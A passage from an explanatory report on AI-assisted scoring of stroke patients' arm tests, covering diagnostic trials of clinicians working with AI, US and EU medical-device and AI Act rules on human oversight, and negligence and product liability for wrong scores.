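Some of the studies also tested the model alone, and clinicians with the model did not always beat it. Later trials make the pattern clearer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases, and an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their first three. The trial's discussion also gives results from Everett and colleagues, who tried two ways of working with an AI. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The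 human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the AI alone as well as the ten clinicians whose estimates of pregnancy age it improved. The last column below shows how much of the distance between people and the AI the combination covered:

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera) | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
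| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Clinical cases (Everett) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Age of a pregnancy, average error (Nicolson) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 9.4 days | 55% |

In each case the AI helped people considerably, but they would have done better to copy its answers. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, a language model helped doctors very little. Doctors who had the model scored 2 points higher than doctors with their usual resources (interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups.

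In the kidney trial, clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from correct suggestions they did not follow. This is underreliance, whereas researchers usually worry about overreliance. The AI was also right much more often than the clinicians, so it had fewer chances to mislead them.

Averages hide differences between individuals. In Nicolson's study, two participants agreed with the AI on every image, while another agreed on only 29%. Nicolson and colleagues note that the participants were not trained to estimate a pregnancy's age in this way, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI. A rehabilitation clinic could see a modest average benefit even if one therapist copied the software and another ignored it.

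The language models had an advantage in most of these trials because someone had already gathered the findings and written them up as a case. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, which appeared in 2026 in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, similarly argues that the tests isolate complex reasoning and do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. Before scoring an arm test, a therapist has to position the patient, notice any pain and decide whether a poor attempt was a fair test.

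### Skin disease, expertise and the order of events

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, which appeared in 2026 in the journal *Nature Medicine*, Xu, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at how explanations affect people with different levels of expertise. They ran two experiments, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, according to the abstract on Stanford University's website.

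The lay people decided whether a mole in a photograph was cancerous. The physicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases that a photograph might show. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence level alone, or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's reasons in plain words.

Both groups became more accurate with the AI. But the language model's explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Zewe reports that they also became more confident in their wrong answers and found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, said that a wrong output hurt these users more than a right one helped them. They still gained overall because the AI was usually right. If a wrong output lowered accuracy by 20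 points and a right one raised it by 10, for example, the AI would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to improve accuracy overall.

The physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. They did best when shown only the diagnosis, and the language model's explanations helped them least.

The most likely reason a wrong diagnosis could help is that the physicians were making a list, and a wrong suggestion can still prompt a doctor to think of other possibilities. In a trial described in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (2026), doctors considered slightly more diagnoses with AI assistance than without it (2.09 on average, against 1.95). A wrong movement score has no such benefit, because a 2 that should have been a 1 gives the therapist nothing else to consider.

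The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between them. Wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, so expertise doesn't always protect people.

People with less expertise usually have more to gain. In the same skin-cancer trial, AI assistance raised accuracy from 30.7% to 54.7% among trainees from outside dermatology, and from 43.8% to 53.9% among all the non-expert doctors. Similarly, in the stroke experiment on delegation, novices gained but therapists did not. In Xu's study, the users who deferred most also did worst without help, so the people who could gain most from help were also the least able to catch an error.

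People who saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own view tended to defer to it more, although the researchers were cautious about this finding. Zewe's account suggests that users should commit to a view first and then check what other diagnoses the AI offers.

In rehabilitation, a therapist who scores every task before seeing the software's score keeps her independent judgment but saves no time. If she sees the software's score first, she may save time but is more likely to accept its mistakes. A clinic could compromise by hiding the software's score on a random sample of tasks until the therapist has entered her own. This would also let the clinic keep measuring how often she and the software disagree.

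### Combining answers by rule

People and AI together can beat either alone when the people don't have to decide whether to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of errors. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that the researchers simulated the groups from doctors' existing answers and five models' answers to the same cases, so no doctor worked with a model.

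A similar rule for movement scoring might use software to settle disagreements between two therapists. Suppose that each therapist is right on 80% of yes-or-no judgments, the software is right on 71%, and their errors are independent. The therapists are both right on 64% of videos and disagree on 32%. If the software's answer decides the disagreements, the expected accuracy is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.71 = 0.867

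So software that is less accurate than either therapist could raise accuracy from 80% to almost 87%.

This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but therapists tend to disagree about difficult videos, and software may also be less accurate on those. If it were right only half the time on them, accuracy would be 0.64 + 0.16, which is 80% again. The only direct evidence comes from the tasks on which xAARA's two therapists disagreed. It doesn't support using xAARA's preferred model as a tiebreaker, although nobody established the correct scores for those tasks. The method also needs two therapists, whom most clinics would struggle to spare.

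### Swallowing rehabilitation

The closest pooled evidence from rehabilitation concerns difficulty swallowing, which is common after a stroke and can let food or liquid into the lungs. *Human–AI collaboration for dysphagia rehabilitation from effectiveness to implementation complexity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 1,012 participants, an average of about 33 per study. Some participants were healthy volunteers who tested systems meant for patients.

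The review counts a system as collaborative if at least one component uses AI, for example to adjust exercises or give feedback, and a clinician has some role, such as approving the plan or supervising. This definition covers much more than joint decisions. The studies mainly tested whether treatment with AI support works, and they do not show whether a clinician and an AI together judge a patient's swallowing better than either does alone.

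Yang and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence with GRADE, a standard scale from high to very low. Evidence of moderate or low certainty showed short-term improvements in how well patients could eat and drink and in physiological measures. These gains faded within weeks of treatment ending. Patients also practised much less once clinicians stopped supervising them. The evidence on the algorithms' accuracy was of very low certainty because researchers had mostly tested them on healthy volunteers.

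The most common serious obstacle to adoption was difficulty using the systems, due to problems such as cognitive impairment, unfamiliarity with technology and awkward interfaces. The reviewers rated this obstacle as high in 61.3% of cases, which matches 19 of the 31 studies. They conclude that supervised rehabilitation after stroke is ready for trials in ordinary clinics, but the evidence for unsupervised use is insufficient.

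The most useful result for movement scoring is that research on swallowing and research on arm scoring have produced different kinds of evidence first. Swallowing studies provide some evidence that patients benefit, but very little that the algorithms measure swallowing correctly. Arm-scoring studies have measured agreement many times, but no trial has tested whether patients recover better. Good results in one field cannot fill the gap in the other, because a swallowing exercise may help patients even if the algorithm behind it measures badly.

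### What carries over to movement scoring

Findings about how people respond to advice probably carry over best to rehabilitation. In several kinds of task, people have anchored on an answer they saw first, and individuals have varied widely. There is no obvious reason therapists would respond differently.

The comparison with the better of person and AI is much harder to apply to rehabilitation, because it requires knowing who is right. A pathologist can examine a mole under a microscope, and the fake reviews in the hotel study could be identified. In movement scoring, the reference is another therapist's opinion, and the software has often learned from that same therapist.

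Scoring against a therapist's judgments can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference therapist is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no judgments about movements. Software that reproduced all 100 judgments would score 100%, while a therapist and an AI who together judged every movement correctly would score 90%. Adding the therapist would appear to lower accuracy, even though the pair had corrected the software's 10 errors.

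So the rule that people gain when they are stronger than the AI is difficult to apply here. Even taken at face value, the stroke results do not follow it closely. In the delegation experiment, therapists using the distance display were more accurate than the AI, so the pooled evidence would predict a gain, but they did slightly worse with the AI's help than alone. With nine therapists, the small loss could easily be chance.

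A better reference would be motion capture, or a panel of therapists who had no part in training the software, because either would be independent of what the software learned.

The same references could provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. Therapists could practise by scoring a recording, then seeing the software's answer, and then the panel's score or the measured trunk movement. They might discover, for instance, that the software misses sideways leans. Measured movements are safer feedback where they exist, because a panel's scores would partly teach therapists to agree with the panel. Patients' recovery would be much less useful as feedback, because it takes months and depends on much besides one score.

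Unlike most diagnosis, movement scoring is repeated to see whether a patient has changed. Suppose a patient's true ARAT total rises from 30 to 34. A scorer who is always 3 points too generous records 33 and then 37, which gives the correct improvement of 4 points. A scorer who is right on average but varies by 3 points either way could record 33 and then 31, and report a decline. The pooled studies measure the accuracy of single answers, and by that measure the second scorer would do better. The first is more useful to a therapist deciding whether treatment is working. A trial of joint scoring would need to test patients at least twice to distinguish between the two kinds of scorer.

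## When assessment software counts as a medical device

A hypothetical product combines features of the systems described so far. A therapist uses a tablet to film a patient doing the ARAT. For each task, the software suggests a score and shows the three measurements that most influenced it, such as how far the trunk moved. The therapist accepts or changes the score, then uses the results to plan therapy.

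This product would almost certainly be a medical device in both the United States and the European Union. US law exempts some decision support software, but this product would not qualify because it analyses video. EU law has no such exemption, and an independent body usually has to assess software that informs treatment before it can be sold.

### The four US criteria

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

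1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as the electrodes that record a heartbeat.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
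4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Occupational and physical therapists count as health care professionals. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may argue for another way of meeting the law.

The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. The four criteria, which are in the statute, did not change. The most relevant change here concerns software that gives a single answer instead of a list.

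### Why video takes the product outside the exemption

The imagined product fails the first criterion. The FDA counts an image as medical if it was acquired for a medical purpose or if software analyses it for one, so a relative's phone video would also count. One of the agency's examples of analysis is making measurements on an image, and the product does this when it locates the patient's joints and calculates how far the trunk moved.

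Software that used body-worn sensors instead of a camera would still fail the criterion. A signal acquisition system can be attached to the body or outside it, and a pattern means repeated measurements of a signal. In one of the FDA's examples, software fails the criterion by analysing five successive intervals between heartbeats. A motion sensor takes far more measurements than that during a single reach.

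None of the FDA's examples involves a video of someone moving. The closest analogy may be software that analyses a short voice recording and makes recommendations about mental health. At a public briefing in March 2026, an official said such software would likely fail the first two criteria, even if a published study had validated its recommendations, according to the transcript of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that analyses a short video of an arm would probably fail them too.

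The software has to analyse the video to produce an ARAT score. The maker could object that the score is a single result, like a blood glucose test, which the FDA treats as medical information, but that applies to the score only once it is in the patient's record. In radiology, the FDA likewise regulates software that analyses a scan to generate findings, but does not intend to regulate software that drafts a report from a radiologist's own findings.

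If the therapist scores all 19 tasks by eye and types in the results, software that lists suitable exercises from clinical guidelines could be exempt. It analyses no image or signal, so it meets the first criterion, though it must also meet the others. Yet a bad list of exercises could harm a patient more directly than a wrong score. The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software uses, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do.

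### One suggested score

The product would probably fail the second criterion too. In the FDA's examples, software that analyses images or signals generally fails both criteria, because the agency does not treat this raw data as medical information.

The third criterion is less clear. The FDA accepts lists of options but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and a suggested score of 2 looks more like a specific output. Under a January 2026 policy, however, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, the policy covers software that recommends a single course of care for chronic low back pain based on a patient's history and clinical findings. At the briefing, the FDA official confirmed that the policy can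 also cover a single risk score.

The ARAT scorer does not qualify for this policy because it fails the first criterion. A version that gave recommendations to patients at home would also fail the third, which covers only software for professionals.

### Can the therapist review the basis of the score?

The fourth criterion concerns how a therapist uses the software, though meeting it would not stop the product from counting as a medical device. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it and how well it worked in testing. They should also describe the patients in the data, so that a professional can judge whether her own patients are similar. The software should flag missing or corrupted patient information.

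In one of the agency's examples of software that fails, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. But users cannot tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers kept the development and validation data independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The ARAT scorer could come closer to meeting the criterion. Its display shows the most influential measurements, and it could warn the therapist when a cup hid the patient's fingers. Its maker would also have to state whether it tested the software on separate patients, since Guo and colleagues did not report this. The model's complexity need not be an obstacle, because the FDA accepts that even software built on a large language model may meet the criterion.

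The therapist can also watch the video and apply the ARAT's scoring rule herself. This is a truly independent check, but doing it for every score would save little time, as with xAARA. If a maker advertises that therapists can save time by checking only the doubtful scores, it intends them to rely on the software for the rest. That would be hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion.

The FDA accounts for overreliance, which it calls automation bias, by considering how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because professionals may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Scoring a recorded arm test is not urgent, but the therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment still became less accurate when the AI was wrong.

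The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends, which the FDA judges largely by the information the software provides. It does not require the maker to show that therapists catch wrong scores, so a maker could meet it without measuring how often users accept the software's errors. Some developers may need to test usability, according to the guidance. When asked at the briefing what evidence would be enough, the FDA official had no specific recommendations, but said the agency may request usability tests if it doubts that a product meets the criterion.

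A scorer that does not meet the exemption is a device, but the FDA will not necessarily review the evidence for it before sale. Some devices are exempt from premarket review, and the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some kinds of software. A maker who is unsure whether a product is a device can ask the FDA to decide.

### How the European Union classifies it

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, injury or disability. The label, instructions and advertisements all count as evidence of that intention. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, explains the rules in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Software that supports a professional's decision can be a device, and the MDR does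 not exempt software whose reasoning the professional can check.

The product that recommends exercises from typed-in scores, which might be exempt in the United States, would probably be a device in the EU. One of the MDCG's examples is software that uses information such as X-rays and range of motion to recommend rehabilitation exercises for musculoskeletal pain. The possible harm from a product affects its risk class but not whether it is a device.

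Device classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, which the Johner Institute quotes, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Sidley's *Software as Medical Device* (2019) interprets the MDCG's original guidance as making IIa the default for medical software.

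The scorer stays in class IIa or higher even if a therapist makes the final decision, because the EU rule covers software that provides information someone else uses to decide. In the United States, by contrast, a therapist's ability to review the reasons can help exempt a product.

The main part of Rule 11 would apply even if the maker described the scorer as a monitoring tool, because therapists use ARAT scores to choose treatment. The rule has a separate part for software that monitors physiological processes, but Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the MDCG reserves this part for software intended only for monitoring.

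Class IIa seems most likely for the scorer, because the evidence that a wrong score could cause serious harm is only indirect. The argument for IIb would be stronger if a hospital used the scores to decide who has surgery on a stiff arm. It is unclear whether recovery lost by ending therapy early counts as a deterioration.

### When a device becomes high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it calls high-risk. According to joint answers from the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG, 2025), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check devices before sale. Devices in class IIa and above need this check, so the ARAT scorer would be high-risk. The AI Act does not change the scorer's class under the MDR.

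A hospital that built the same scorer for its own use could avoid high-risk status, even though patients would face the same errors. The MDR allows health institutions to make devices in-house under certain conditions, and the MDCG lists these devices as needing no notified body and therefore not high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only assist the user. This does not help the scorer's maker, because the scorer is a medical device in its own right.

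| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the ARAT from video or sensors, for a therapist | Device | Device, probably class IIa, and high-risk AI |
| Gives the same scores directly to a patient at home | Device | Device, class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI |
| Lists exercises from scores a therapist typed in | Possibly exempt | Device, probably class IIa, and high-risk if it uses AI |

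### What the AI Act requires of the maker and the hospital

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations. Oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks and how independently it works.

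Article 26 puts duties on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The MDCG warns against confusing the deployer with the "user" in the MDR, the professional or layperson who uses the device. A hospital is normally the deployer and its therapist the user, though a therapist in private practice could be both.

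A general warning about automation bias would make therapists aware of it but might not change how they score, so more specific information would be more useful. If outside clinicians had rejected a third of the software's top scores, as they did with xAARA, the screen could advise therapists to recheck every top score. The hospital would also need to allow time for this, because therapists cannot make good use of their authority to override a score if they have no time to watch the video.

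OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* similarly advises makers to state who can override the output, what training those people need and how the maker will control automation bias. It adds that a stop button alone is not a strategy for human oversight.

### The dates now in force

The Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the original deadline as 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2028. An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as screening job applicants. The MDR already applies, regardless of these dates.

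Products on the market before August 2028 have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are covered too. A scorer released in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

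Makers and hospitals already have a duty to take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment weakened this duty, so they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could hold a training session without testing whether its therapists had learned when to doubt a score.

The oversight requirements could also change before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where makers can skip some of the Act's requirements because other product law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Dropping Article 14 for medical devices would be hard to justify, since the MDCG acknowledges that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

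### Showing that human review works

Neither the FDA's fourth criterion nor the AI Act specifies what share of wrong scores a therapist must catch. The AI Act comes closer to requiring proof that therapists catch them, because oversight must be effective and a notified body could ask how the maker knows it is. But the maker might satisfy the notified body with a clear display, an override button and training materials, which don't show that therapists notice wrong scores.

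The maker's own claims may do more to determine what evidence it needs. Under the MDR, clinical evidence must support any claim about a product's medical purpose, and the MDCG explains that software without this support cannot carry the CE mark, which devices need for sale in the EU. A study of agreement may be enough if the maker claims only that the software's scores agree with experts' scores, but a maker that claims therapists score more accurately with the software should have to test therapists with and without it. A high agreement figure describes only the software, so a hospital can check whether a product's published evidence also includes a test of therapists using it.

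Such a test is feasible. Suppose the scorer is wrong on 5.8% of tasks, as xAARA was, and the maker wants to know what share of those errors therapists catch, to within about 10 percentage points. That takes roughly 96 wrong scores, so the therapists would have to review

96 / 0.058 ≈ 1,655 tasks

At 2.5 minutes per task, this would take about 69 hours, or three and a half hours for each of 20 therapists. The maker would need somewhat more time because one therapist's decisions tend to resemble each other. Planting extra errors would shorten the test but could make therapists unusually wary.

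The July amendment also makes it easier to run such a test in real clinics, because it extends the AI Act's provisions for pre-sale real-world testing to AI in medical devices, with safeguards. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which could help hospitals continue the check after sale. If those records included both the suggested and the final score, a hospital could see how often therapists overrode the software, but it would need independent scores of the same videos to learn whether the therapists were right.

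## Who answers for a wrong joint score

Medical device law governs what a maker must do before it sells a scoring tool. If a wrong score later injures a patient, negligence and product liability law determine who has to pay.

Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke takes the ARAT and leans her trunk to lift a block onto a shelf. The software scores the movement as normal (3), although the correct score is 2. Her therapist accepts the 3, concludes that the arm has recovered, and cuts therapy from three sessions a week to one. Six weeks later, the patient leans the same way to reach into a kitchen cupboard, loses her balance, and breaks her wrist.

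### What the therapist and her employer owed

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A patient has to show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* sets out. A therapist clearly owes her patient a duty, so an English court would concentrate on whether she breached it and whether the breach caused harm.

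A wrong score is not necessarily a breach of the therapist's duty of care. Under the test from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of her peers would accept what she did, but since Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), a court can reject an accepted practice that is illogical. If the lean was slight, some competent therapists would also have given a 3, since trained raters sometimes disagree. If the lean was obvious and the therapist never watched the patient or the video, her defence is much weaker.

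Accepting the score and cutting therapy were separate decisions. Even if accepting the score was reasonable, a therapist who cut therapy because of that one task score, without asking how the patient reached for things at home, might be negligent.

Expert witnesses would have little established practice to go by, so the maker's instructions and the hospital's policy would matter a lot. If the maker had told users to recheck every top score, a therapist who skipped the check would struggle to defend herself. If the hospital had told her to check only low-confidence scores, and the wrong score had 99% confidence, much of the blame would move to the hospital.

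The patient would normally sue the therapist's employer. English law makes employers vicariously liable for their staff, so a hospital pays for a therapist's negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. An NHS therapist is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, but her regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council, can investigate her. The hospital also has a duty of its own to take care in choosing the software, training staff and giving them time to check the software's output.

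Vicarious liability does not cover the software's own mistakes, because software cannot be a negligent employee. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in English law. If the therapist's reliance was reasonable and the hospital took proper care, neither is liable to the patient, who has to seek compensation from the software's maker.

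| Defendant | What it owed | What the patient must prove, besides causation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Reasonable skill in scoring and in planning therapy | No responsible body of therapists would have done the same, or the practice was illogical |
| Employer | Payment for her negligence, and care of its own in introducing the software | Her negligence, or a failing such as too little training or time |
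| Maker | Careful design, testing and warnings, and a product that is not defective | Carelessness, or a defect even if the maker was careful |

### Proving that the score caused the fall

Causation may be the hardest part of the case to prove. The patient must show that a correct score would probably have preserved her three sessions, and that those sessions would probably have prevented her fall. If funding for her therapy was about to end anyway, the claim could fail on the first point.

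Invented figures show the difficulty of the second step. Suppose that 10 in 100 similar patients fall within six months on full therapy and 15 in 100 on reduced therapy. The reduction accounts for five of the 15 falls, so the chance that it caused this particular fall is

(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

A civil court needs a probability above 50% that the reduction in sessions caused her fall, so on statistics alone, the reduction would have to more than double the risk of falling. Nobody has measured that risk for patients with wrong movement scores. The details of her fall could still help her case, for example if she fell while making the movement that the cancelled sessions would have corrected.

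Claiming for lost recovery is even harder than claiming for a fall. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance. A stroke patient whose chance of regaining full use of her elbow fell from 40% to 25% would face the same obstacle.

### When the maker has to pay

The patient could sue the maker for negligence, for example because it tested the software on too few people who lean. She could also sue under product liability, where she must prove that a defect injured her but not that the maker was careless.

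A single wrong score is weak evidence of a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect, and nobody can reasonably expect software to agree with therapists on every task when therapists disagree with each other. A pattern of errors is stronger evidence, and a court could well call the software defective if it regularly missed sideways leans and the maker's instructions never mentioned it.

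In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods, and it is uncertain whether software sold on its own counts as goods. A scoring system that comes with its own cameras would fit the Act more easily than one a clinic downloads onto a tablet.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

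The revised directive would make this patient's claim easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make it plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose what it knows, such as its test results for patients who lean. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, or if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act's oversight duties could therefore eventually help her. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

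Under the directive, the maker of a defective product is liable for the whole injury even if someone else's mistake also helped cause it, so the therapist's acceptance of the score does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract or with a label such as "for decision support only", though the label may affect how safe people can expect the product to be.

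A hospital that builds a scorer for its own use could count as the manufacturer, but the scorer could avoid high-risk status under the AI Act. In-house software might therefore face lighter rules than commercial software before use, but similar liability afterwards.

The directive does not cover the therapist's negligence, which still falls under each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier but withdrew it in 2025.

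In the United States, state law governs claims against both the therapist and the maker. A patient suing a therapist usually needs an expert to explain what a reasonably competent therapist would have done. A patient suing the maker may have to establish that software is a product, and courts have disagreed on this. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead. Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient, so it matters what the maker told the therapist.

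### The therapist rejects a correct score

Now suppose the software correctly gives the movement a 2. The therapist thinks the patient reached normally, changes the score to 3 and cuts therapy. The patient falls as before.

She now has almost no claim against the maker, because the software was right. She might argue that it raised so many false alarms that therapists reasonably learned to ignore it, but she would need evidence of that history. The therapist and the hospital are the only obvious defendants.

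The software does not change the legal test for the therapist. If the lean was obvious, giving a 3 was careless with or without the software. If it was slight, a responsible therapist could have disagreed with the software. But the hospital's records contain a written warning that she overruled, and that warning will look more persuasive after the fall than it did when she gave the score.

A therapist could in principle also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026, concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Stevens & Bolton point out that the statement is guidance and does not bind courts. For movement scoring, a claim that a therapist should have used AI looks weak at present. The experiments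 have not shown that experienced therapists score more accurately with the software, so a competent therapist has good reason to work without it.

Another of the statement's conclusions is that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. So if a company builds an arm-test scorer on someone else's model, the patient's claim will probably be against that company, not the model's developer.

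### Courts and mock jurors

No reported judgment appears to concern a therapist who followed or overrode an AI's movement score. Few cases on harm from AI have reached the English courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

Court cases about older software offer some guidance. Mello and Guha (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) analysed 51 US court decisions about physical injuries involving software, most of which was not AI. In one such case, Lowe v. Cerner (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a badly designed system for ordering care had contributed to a patient's brain injury. The case against the software company could continue even though a clinician had entered the order.

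Experiments with mock jurors suggest how people might judge the two versions of the fall. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve participants' judgement of the doctor.

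Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a closer parallel in *NEJM AI*. Their participants read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the bleed case, nearly three quarters sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with half if the AI had missed it too. The difference was smaller in the cancer case, but in the same direction. Using an AI that also missed the problem did not clearly protect the radiologist more than using no AI.

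These results suggest that, in the case of the fall, rejecting a correct score would hurt a therapist's defence more than accepting a wrong one would help it. That gives her a reason to go along with the software even when she disagrees. In the earlier example, a therapist who always went along with it would be right on 71 videos in 100 instead of 80.

Information about the AI's errors can weaken this pressure. In the bleed case, participants sided with the patient less often after learning how many of the AI's alarms were false. A therapist's lawyer would want the maker's error rates in evidence. But these participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury, and a missed brain bleed is a more dramatic error than a missed trunk lean. English clinical negligence cases also go before a judge, who may react differently.

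Physicians and the public also assign blame somewhat differently. In a US survey by Khullar and colleagues (2021), 66% of the public and 57% of physicians thought a physician should be responsible for an error in AI-assisted care. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the software company responsible (44% versus 33%).

### The UK commission's answer

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's members agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

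The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked the public about almost the same two cases as above, a professional who follows a wrong AI answer and one who overrides a right one. Its *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* covers 761 responses to the whole consultation. Respondents disagreed about whether the professional, the care provider or the manufacturer should be primarily liable, but many wanted them to share liability.

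They also disagreed about how badly current law works. Among patients and the public, 75% called existing laws unfit for AI, compared with 50% of health professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the laws work in most cases but leave gaps. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the whole of each group.

At one meeting on liability, AI companies worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for errors that the software and the wider system helped to cause. The companies preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. At another, lawyers, clinicians and regulators warned that the NHS could bear most of the financial risk while companies further up the supply chain avoid it. Calling a product a "decision support tool" can reinforce this imbalance, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's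 *Research Engagement Report*.

The commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, propose a shared-responsibility model in which manufacturers, care providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out each party's risk controls and commitments. The aim is that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to the report as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The health department should also bring health organisations together to ensure that patients who receive substandard care have access to redress.

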